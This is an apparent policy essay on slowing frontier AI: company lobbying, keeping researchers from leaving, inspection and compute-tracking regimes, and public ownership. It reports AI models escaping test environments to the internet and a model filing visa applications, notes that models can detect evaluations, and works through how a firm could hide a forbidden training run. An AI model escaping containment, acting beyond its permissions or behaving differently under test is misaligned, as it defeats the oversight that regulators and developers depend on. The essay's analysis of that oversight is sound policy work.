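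Political money comes from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override stricter state laws, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

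On September 12, 2026, Amodei of Anthropic and Altman of OpenAI called for slower AI development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. By that night the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had disagreed with the idea two days earlier. Fortune reported that President Trump resisted these calls. The White House signed an accord with the companies later that month, but its commitments were voluntary.

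Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Amodei should set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader has less to fear from a slowdown that binds everyone. But Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, and both were trying to catch up with Anthropic. Match manufacturers also had commercial reasons to welcome a federal law, but the law still worked.

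The companies' requests have limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He does want the government to be able to block a training run or release that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. A government that shared Lifland's view could not count on the companies' support, and company lobbyists might still try to weaken individual clauses of a milder bill.

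In the fall of 2026, the president was a bigger obstacle to federal rules than the heads of the companies those rules would bind. He could have approved a joint agreement under section 708 without asking Congress.

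## Keeping researchers from continuing the work elsewhere

A limit on training binds companies, but the researchers who know how to build frontier models can resign and take that knowledge elsewhere. Governments that closed weapons programs faced a similar problem, even though they had employed the scientists themselves.

### Weapons scientists after the programs closed

Weapons programs required staff to get a clearance before they saw anything important and to keep the secrets after they left. In the United States, the rules on restricted data bind even people who never worked for the government. But these secrecy requirements do little to help scientists who have lost their income.

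South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation shrank from 8,200 employees to 2,900 as the government cut its budget after 1990. In April 1993 it laid off 16 missile and nuclear scientists, who later threatened to reveal secrets, including the foreign suppliers of equipment for the bombs, unless they received severance pay. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), which relied on South African press reports, they also said repeatedly that they would build bombs for anyone who guaranteed their salaries. They reportedly made these offers even though South Africa had made such work a crime for its citizens the previous August.

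The scientists' offer to build bombs may have been mostly a bargaining move. They had no enriched uranium, and each South African bomb needed an estimated 55 kilograms of it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Their threat to reveal the names of suppliers was more credible, and severance pay for 16 people would have been a cheap way to remove it.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists were working at its institutes, and many then lost their jobs or much of their pay. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up a science center in Moscow that would pay them for civilian research, and a similar center followed in Ukraine. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the pay at $20 to $22 a day, compared with about $4 for the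 average Russian worker. By the end of 2000, the United States had funded 590 projects on subjects such as cancer drugs and reactor safety, employing about 9,700 senior scientists.

The National Academies concluded in 1996 that the Moscow center had improved international security at a modest cost, but most of the scientists it funded still worked at institutes that also developed weapons. In 2000, American money reached about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and auditors had no right to ask what they did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defense ministry never applied, so the program did not reach some of the people who worried American officials most.

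The best evidence that the money worked comes from *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists presented in 2005. About 20 percent said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no difference. The survey measured only what people said they might do, and scientists who sought Western grants may already have preferred the West.

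A parallel program at the US Department of Energy was less well targeted. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined projects that had paid about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half had never claimed weapons experience, and that 972 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a program meant to move people out of weapons work was helping to keep the weapons institutes open. Foreign donors had put about $1 billion into the Moscow center by 2011, when Russia was withdrawing from it, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

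### How often AI researchers move

AI researchers change employers often, and they usually go to a competitor. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two. An earlier study found that OpenAI had kept 67 percent of the people it hired over two years and Anthropic 80 percent (Fortune, 2025).

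Researchers who move between American companies do not weaken a national limit on training, because their new employer has to obey it too. They can weaken a restriction on a single company, because they can continue the work at a competitor. They also spread each company's methods through the industry, which makes those methods harder to keep from anyone else.

Start-ups are a bigger concern when they are abroad. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes the company's goal as building superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. An American law could reach DeepMind's London laboratory through its owner, Alphabet, but would have much less power over a British company founded by former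 DeepMind staff.

California law makes it easy for researchers to leave for a rival, because the state has refused since 1872 to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining or starting a competing business. Since 2024 this has explicitly covered contracts signed in other states. Companies can still sue over stolen secrets. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. Apple alleges, according to the article, that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. Congress could override California law and make non-compete clauses binding for AI researchers. But the clauses would work only if an employer wanted to sue, and they would mostly stop moves within the United States, where a training limit would already apply.

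Foreign nationals have more places to go than American citizens do, and American AI depends heavily on them. They earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, and about 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born abroad, according to Lawfare, though many of those workers have since become citizens. Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) reports that 25 of 42 top American AI start-ups have at least one immigrant founder. The leading developers are also hiring more people on temporary H-1B visas for skilled workers. Business Today (2026) reports that certified applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

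Most of the leading Chinese researchers who came to the United States have so far stayed despite political tensions, according to a study described in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Chinese companies and universities now offer frontier work that was scarce there five or ten years ago. Stanford HAI also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 percent since 2017. An American limit on training would give researchers already in the country another reason to look for work abroad.

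### Requiring a license to help foreign developers

The government already restricts what some Americans may do for foreign employers. Under an export rule, "US persons" need a Commerce Department license before they support certain activities abroad, including making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, helping the military intelligence services of listed countries, and developing certain chips in China. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "support" covers any job or service that a person knows may assist the activity. The department can also tell an individual, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular job needs a license.

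Within days after the department extended the rule to Chinese chipmaking in October 2022, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. In May 2025 the department warned that the rule might also cover Americans who help train AI models for Chinese companies, if they know the models will serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

Ordinary commercial training is harder to cover. The Export Control Reform Act lists the kinds of foreign activity the department may restrict in this way, and developing a general-purpose model isn't one of them. Congress would probably have to add it. A researcher could then argue that the rule interfered with his freedom to work, and with his freedom of speech if it covered teaching or informal advice. A narrow definition, such as paid work on training runs above a compute threshold, would be easier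 to defend.

The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so they gain nothing by leaving before it takes effect. It applies to foreign researchers on temporary visas only while they are in the United States. It would therefore encourage foreign companies to recruit these researchers, and would give them a reason to avoid becoming permanent residents.

### Secrecy, paid leave and public jobs

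A government can impose secrecy most easily on people who have agreed to it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from former CIA officer Frank Snepp's book because he had published it without the review he had promised to accept. AI researchers have made promises like this only to their employers, who may choose not to enforce them. Congress could make a similar promise a condition of working on licensed frontier models. Applying this requirement to what people already know would be much closer to a prior restraint on speech. The requirement would also need an exception for warnings to regulators, or it could silence employees who had seen something dangerous.

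Secrecy could also drive researchers away. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and began holding some back for six months. Zeki's researchers think this made the company less attractive to scientists, and its ratio of hires to departures fell over the same period. The connection is uncertain, since competitors were also offering more money and valuable shares. But many researchers care about publishing, and a foreign university could let them publish freely.

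Paying people not to continue raises fewer legal problems, as long as they can refuse. A daily grant of $21 for 250 working days comes to $5,250 a year, so the science centers could have supported all 75,000 senior weapons scientists for about $394 million a year. AI researchers cost far more. If the government paid $1 million a year to each of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data, it would spend $20.9 billion a year. It could reduce this by choosing the 2,000 people who knew most about training frontier models, at a cost of $2 billion. (The $1 million is only an assumption, and the best-known researchers earn much more.)

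The government could also hire some of these researchers to test models or work on alignment and security. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Defense Production Act already lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more. The act also provides for a reserve of executives to serve in an emergency, though the reserve has no active units. The government could not force anyone to take such a job, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude.

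Public jobs would maintain researchers' skills, much as American grants kept Russian weapons institutes supplied with young staff. That would be useful under a moratorium, because the companies might need those researchers again when it ended. Under a permanent ban, the government would be maintaining a team that could restart the work if a later president wanted.

### Visas and travel

A government can use visas to control who may enter or stay, but not to stop someone from leaving. If the government barred foreign staff from frontier models for years, rather than for two weeks as happened at Anthropic in June 2026, many would move to foreign developers.

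If a training limit led companies to lay off staff, immigration law would send some of the people the government most wanted to keep to other countries. An H-1B worker who loses his job normally has 60 days to find another employer, change his status or leave the country. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has proposed abolishing this grace period. A government that wanted restraint would do better to extend it to a year or two and offer permanent residence to researchers who left frontier work.

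Foreign nationals have no general right to an American visa, but the government cannot lawfully use immigration law to punish a company for its opinions. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its public positions on AI could expose its staff to "targeted immigration or visa actions." That risk could make foreign employees less willing to support restraint in public or to report a violation.

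China has gone further by limiting travel. Since the start of 2026, its officials have restricted foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that on September 15 China introduced rules allowing exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. The rules also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, though RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, says it is unclear how officials will enforce them. Later that month, some AI and chip executives learned that their spouses and children would need permission for even short trips abroad.

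Chinese officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the purchase. China's travel limits show that a government can control the movements of private employees without owning their employer. But China wants its researchers to keep building frontier AI at home, so the limits are little evidence of whether a country could persuade researchers to stop. Bloomberg suggested that the policy might lead ambitious researchers to emigrate early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

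An American president would find such limits on travel much harder to impose. In 1964 the Supreme Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of Communist organizations. In 1981 it let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. A court might therefore accept a travel ban on someone suspected of carrying stolen model weights, but probably not one on a whole profession. The United States has also ratified a treaty that protects everyone's right to leave any country, with an exception for national security. Congress usually debates a bill in public for months, so researchers who feared a travel ban would have time to leave.

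### What a researcher can do without the computers

A frontier researcher who leaves still needs money and chips. At $2 per chip per hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips costs about $139 million. Ineffable's first funding round would pay for nearly eight such runs if the company spent it on nothing else. A well-known researcher can therefore raise enough for a training run that exceeds a plausible legal threshold, so the need for capital is a weaker barrier than people sometimes suggest.

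Staying at the frontier costs much more. Ineffable's money would last about three weeks at the rate Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. A new company also has to find data centers with enough advanced chips, and the United States can restrict chip exports. Researchers told Axios that access to computing power strongly influences where they work, so fewer of them would leave because of an American limit if foreign laboratories were also short of chips.

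The greater risk is that a researcher joins an organization that already has the computers. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from his job in the Netherlands to Pakistan, whose government had the money to build them. A researcher who moved to a large Chinese developer could likewise save it months of failed experiments. Researchers who leave could therefore help a well-equipped competitor, but they could not rebuild a frontier company on their own. If the limit is meant to slow the world's most advanced work, this loss is tolerable while foreign developers remain behind. Once they catch up, each researcher who joins them helps advance the frontier.

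### Staff who want restraint

Some researchers would welcome a limit. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, one of the OpenAI employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, said "we shouldn't be playing such games," according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who also endorsed it, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

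Others have left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, the Center for AI Safety reported that month. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. These people make it harder for companies to claim that their staff would never accept a limit. But they are few among thousands of employees, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023.

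Resignations can also weaken restraint inside a company. In October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If many did, the companies would find it harder to recruit, but the remaining staff would be, on average, more eager to continue. Offers of paid leave or public jobs would have a similar effect, because researchers who already worried about the technology would be the most likely to accept. The government would have to pay the others considerably more or rely on controlling their access to chips.

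## Checking whether firms comply

A government that relies on controlling chips has to know what companies do with the chips they already have. South Africa could weigh its bomb uranium every morning and night because it owned the vault. A private developer's training runs, by contrast, are trade secrets. The public usually hears of a model only when the company announces it, and a company may use a model internally without announcing it.

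A government may not have an exact count even of material it owns. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that its records showed 2.8 metric tons more plutonium than it could find, out of about 111 tons the government had made or acquired since 1944. Poor measurement and waste probably explain most of the gap. But the department could search its own plants whenever it liked, whereas inspectors need a legal right to enter a private company's facilities.

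### Inspections of private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private AI developers. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Ink makers, for example, use thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The treaty therefore lets companies make such chemicals but requires governments to declare the plants and admit international inspectors. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, and has a further category for other organic chemicals.

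| Category | Example | Declaration required above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 metric ton, less for the most toxic | 10 tons, less for the most toxic |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tons |

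The British government contacts about 350 organizations a year to collect these figures, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. It must report each year's activity within 90 days of the year's end. It must also forecast the next year's work with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before that year begins, so inspectors can compare what a plant planned with what it did.

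The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), received declarations of facilities or activities for 2023 from 88 countries, and about 77 percent of them met the deadline, according to OPCW (2025). Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites. The inspectorate used to plan 241 industry inspections a year, but it cut the number during the pandemic and carried out 200 in 2024, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 25 years, though they visit the more dangerous plants more often. India had hosted 393 inspections by November 2024, according to its treaty authority, NACWC. Indian law makes it an offense to refuse, delay or obstruct an inspection.

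Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention usually give two to five days' notice. They compare the plant with its declaration and may take samples. The company can cover papers and equipment that have nothing to do with the treaty. The inspectors can also set their analysis software to report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical, which keeps its other ingredients secret. In the United States, the government needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, and samples may not leave the country.

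Chemical companies helped design this system. Their trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and some companies let officials practice inspections in working plants. American manufacturers then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. They expected to lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, because treaty members were going to stop trading some chemicals with nonmembers.

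Governments committed the most serious violations that have become public. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in 2018. Routine visits to declared factories were unlikely to catch either country. The treaty lets a member demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but no member has done so. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that private companies will accept inspectors, but much weaker evidence that inspectors can find hidden violations.

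### Compulsory reports

The least intrusive way to check AI companies is to require them to report their training runs. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's records and premises. Unlike the act's power to issue priority orders, section 705 stays in force for two years after the act expires, so a reporting rule would not end if Congress were briefly late in renewing the act.

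President Biden used section 705 in his October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report the training, how they protected it, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department began collecting reports by late January 2024. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the department had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of defense industries, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. The order's demand was new because it had no end date. President George H.W. Bush had said in 1992 that even collecting survey data this way in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

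A reporting rule would catch a company that exceeded a limit through carelessness or by interpreting the law too loosely, but a company that meant to cheat would leave the training run out of its report. The government could prosecute the executives for lying to a federal agency, which carries up to five years in prison, but only if it learned about the run some other way.

### Incident reports and hired auditors

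State laws require incident reports, and companies have publicly disclosed some break-ins by their models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four by Anthropic's models, which had reached the internet from test environments. In October 2026, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

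The visa case prompted the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to take its first action, a warning to companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification." One of its leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for early warnings of breaches and other failures. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15.

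In all of these cases, someone outside the company was affected and might have found out anyway. A forbidden training run that stays inside a data center has no outside victim, so incident reporting would probably miss it unless the model escaped. Illinois will require annual audits, which go further because an auditor can look for problems the company has not reported. However, the auditor will mainly check whether the company follows its own safety plan, and that plan may well permit larger models.

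The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also relies on auditors. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings.

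On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to convene the board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

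The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and that an auditor might judge controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but a case from financial auditing supports the warning. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

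A good auditor under the accord might discover that a company's monitoring had missed a model reaching the internet. The auditor could not report an oversized training run as a violation, because the accord sets no limit on training. But if Congress later passed a limit, the government would benefit from auditors who already knew the companies' systems.

### Outside testers, employees and resident inspectors

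The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and can test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Its testers could find a dangerous ability that the company had missed or played down, but they would learn little about a model that the company never offered in Europe. They also depend on the company to give them the same model that customers use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly submit a safer version of its model, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

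Employees are the most likely to expose a violation that a company has hidden on purpose. Dozens of engineers work on a large training run, so a company that lied to the government about one would need many of them to keep quiet. California's law on frontier AI protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, which may leave out an engineer who runs the computers. The state's general labor law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. A legal limit on training would therefore make it safer for a worried engineer to speak up, because today the engineer may have no violation to report.

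Companies can make it expensive for employees to speak up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the policy after journalists reported it. A reward could offset such losses. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a $1 billion fine could bring an engineer at least $100 million. But as AI takes over more research work, a company will need fewer people to carry out a secret training run, so fewer will know enough to report it.

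A resident inspector could monitor an AI company without waiting for an informant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, where they read logs, attend meetings and walk around at any hour. Each normally stays no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An inspector with similar access at an AI company could see which training runs were scheduled and how the staff used unreleased models, and would be the best check on internal use. The inspector could still miss a run at a site the company had not disclosed.

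Stationing inspectors at a firm does not ensure that it complies. Federal examiners had permanent offices at the bank Wells Fargo while its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The examiners' agency later admitted that it knew in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices, years before it acted.

The Constitution also limits surprise visits. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a workplace without the owner's consent. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress could largely avoid the problem by licensing large training runs and making resident inspectors a condition of the license.

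### Records of computing use

A government could also track how chips are used. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier run and that auditors of the largest data centers receive continuing, anonymized reports on chip use. Inspectors would visit to check that the reports were accurate and that nobody had tampered with the chips. In effect, this is a material account like the one the IAEA drew up in South Africa, since the hours reported for each purpose have to add up to the hours the chips could have run.

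Belfield also describes a way to check whether chips that a company reports as idle really are. The auditor sends a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is secretly busy returns its answer late. Suppose a company says that 100,000 chips are idle but is using 10,000 of them. If the auditor tests 50, the chance of missing all the busy ones is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. A small sample is therefore enough to expose false claims of idleness. However, the test reveals nothing about the work a busy chip is doing, so it cannot distinguish training from answering customers' questions.

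### A hidden run at three sites

Suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company wants to carry out one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ in secret. It divides the work among three data centers and reports that the chips there are serving customers. Each site has 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the run takes about 87 days.

Each site performs 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit. If the law counted each site's operations separately, the company could report the training truthfully and still comply. The law therefore has to count all the computation that goes into one model, wherever it happens, and regulators need records from all the company's sites.

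The false label is harder to maintain because serving customers leaves different records from training. The bills in this table assume that each chip would produce 1,000 word fragments a second and that customers would pay $1 per million fragments.

| Record | If the chips served customers | If they trained the model | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | About $675 million in sales | No sales | Customers and banks |
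| Network traffic | Answers sent to many thousands of users | Regular bursts between the three sites | Network operators |
| Electricity | Use rises and falls with demand | Nearly constant use for 87 days | Power companies |
| Storage | Few new copies of a model | Large copies saved at regular intervals | Cloud providers |

The missing bills would probably arouse suspicion first. If the company said its own staff had used the chips, an auditor would ask for logs of the staff's requests. Electricity use is weaker evidence, since a company can fill quiet hours with other legitimate work.

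Network records would be the best evidence that the three sites were working together. The sites have to exchange their updates to the model, or they would end up with three different models. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes, so hourly exchanges would send 48 terabytes a day from each site. But researchers have found ways to train with far fewer exchanges, and one 2-terabyte exchange a day would be easy to hide in a large company's traffic.

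The records would also be less clear for the later stages of training, in which a model works through practice problems. Much of that computation consists of writing answers, as it does when the model serves customers, so the best clue that it was training would be that nobody outside the company received the answers.

Records held by other businesses are useful to an investigator because the developer can't alter them. An investigator could compare a developer's records with those of the cloud provider whose chips it rents. Google owns many of its data centers and much of the network between them, so an investigator would have fewer independent records to check against Google's own, and a resident inspector would be more useful there.

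### Secrecy and the number of developers

Companies would object that these records are valuable to others. Competitors can use the size and date of a training run to estimate when the next model will arrive, and an inspector might later work for one of them. A government file showing where every company keeps its weights would attract spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a federal system that held chemical plants' security plans, although the government found no evidence that they copied any. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might also fear that officials would use inspections to punish it for its opinions.

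The chemical inspectors' methods address part of this objection. Auditors could examine records on the company's own premises and take away only the result, such as whether any model had exceeded the limit. Congress could make leaks a crime and bar inspectors from joining a competitor for some years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities carries more risk, because the testers need access to the model itself. A law could avoid that risk by limiting only computation.

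In response to worries about the burden, Belfield argues that a regulator would have to watch only five to ten of the largest companies in the world. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59. If the United States had 50 data centers large enough for a frontier training run, 200 inspections a year would allow four visits to each.

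Ineffable Intelligence's first funding round would pay for several runs of 10²⁶ operations, so Belfield's further claim that no start-up could raise the money for a frontier run now seems too strong. Such a company would still have to get its chips from a few suppliers, who could report the order. Better training methods are the larger threat to this kind of monitoring, as Belfield acknowledges. If a dangerous model came to need only a few thousand chips, or developers could spread a run over many small sites, a regulator would have to watch many ordinary data centers as well.

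## Public ownership as an alternative to regulation

Some people who want slower AI development support public ownership because a government that owned the data centers could enter them without a warrant and halt a training run by instructing its own staff. In 2026 the idea came up in a Senate bill and in talks at the White House, in versions ranging from taking over whole companies to controls that leave all shares privately owned.

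### Taking over the companies

Full nationalization would transfer the companies, or at least their models and data centers, to the state. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The government would have to acquire the weights, the chips and the records of how each company trains its models. This would require an act of Congress and probably more than a trillion dollars for Anthropic alone.

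The government would also take on the companies' bills, including about $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the year after September 2026 even if it stops all training. That is about 1 percent of annual federal spending, so the government could absorb the loss, as South Africa absorbed a much smaller one on its bomb plants. But members of Congress would ask why the chips were idle, and the easiest way to satisfy them would be to put the chips to use.

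A government that took over an AI company might not keep its researchers, which seems to be one reason Beijing is wary of taking over Chinese developers. A government that wants restraint might accept its laboratories falling behind, but it would still worry about their best people joining a foreign competitor.

Public ownership would give the president the kind of command over frontier AI that Nixon had over the Army's biological weapons. The next president would have the same command and could reverse a decision to hold back, as Ronald Reagan did in 1981 when he revived the B-1 bomber that Jimmy Carter had canceled in 1977. A law that limits private companies takes longer to pass than an order takes to issue, but a new president can't repeal it alone. He may still decline to enforce it, as the TikTok case shows.

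### A single government project

The best-known forecast of state control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, after AI had, for example, helped amateurs make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own. The leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

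Aschenbrenner did not think this had to mean literal nationalization. The companies might instead form a joint venture and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The government would then need contracts and control of the most advanced models, but would not need to own shares in the companies. By December 2026, with two years left in the forecast, AI models had broken into other companies' systems and officials were alarmed, but the developers were still separate competitors that had made voluntary promises to the White House.

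He supports the project partly because it would be able to slow down. He imagines that safety tests look ambiguous and someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Private companies could delay only if they all agreed, whereas a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to work on safety. But he also writes that whoever runs the project will have "to build AGI, and to build it fast," so any pause in the race would be short.

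Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a project could pause. The project's main advantage would be a single set of danger thresholds that no domestic competitor could undercut. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer is overtaking it. Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, much as any Toyota production worker can stop the line. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from the project's board.

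The board would also vote before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to any new system. The project could continue only if a supermajority accepted the technical team's evidence that it was safe to do so. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects a project that followed these rules would have to pause. The president could also order a halt, though the order would have to go through someone at the site because the data center would have no outside connection. Making the rules bind a president who wanted to go faster would be much harder. Congress could give the board legal authority, but that would do little if the president could dismiss the members who voted no.

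The people most worried about AI generally do not favor a national AI project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare an American national project with light regulation of private companies. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. They consider misuse by criminals and terrorists less of a risk under the national project, because fewer people would have access to the models, but war and a lasting authoritarian regime more of one. They concede that a later halt might be easier to arrange with fewer developers to coordinate. But they object that the government would set up the project in order to race, and that China would probably respond by racing too or by threatening sabotage.

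A project shared among allies might race a little less. Belfield argues that it would have a clearer lead over its adversaries than a purely American project, giving it less reason to hurry, and that several governments would have to agree on each decision. The project would also be harder to keep secret.

Money may be the best reason to think a state project would be easier to slow. Barnett and Scher put peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at about half a percent of national output, or roughly $160 billion today. American companies were on course to invest close to $600 billion in AI in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore have about a quarter as much money as private investors already provide,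 and it would need new funding from Congress each year.

In March 1971 Congress stopped Boeing's supersonic airliner by voting to end its funding, even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building their own. The government had been paying most of the development costs, and Boeing did not continue without that money. The comparison with AI has limits. An AI project would have military support, which the airliner lacked, and could earn money by selling access to its models, whereas the airlines' orders did not come close to covering the airliner's cost.

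### A public fund with half the shares

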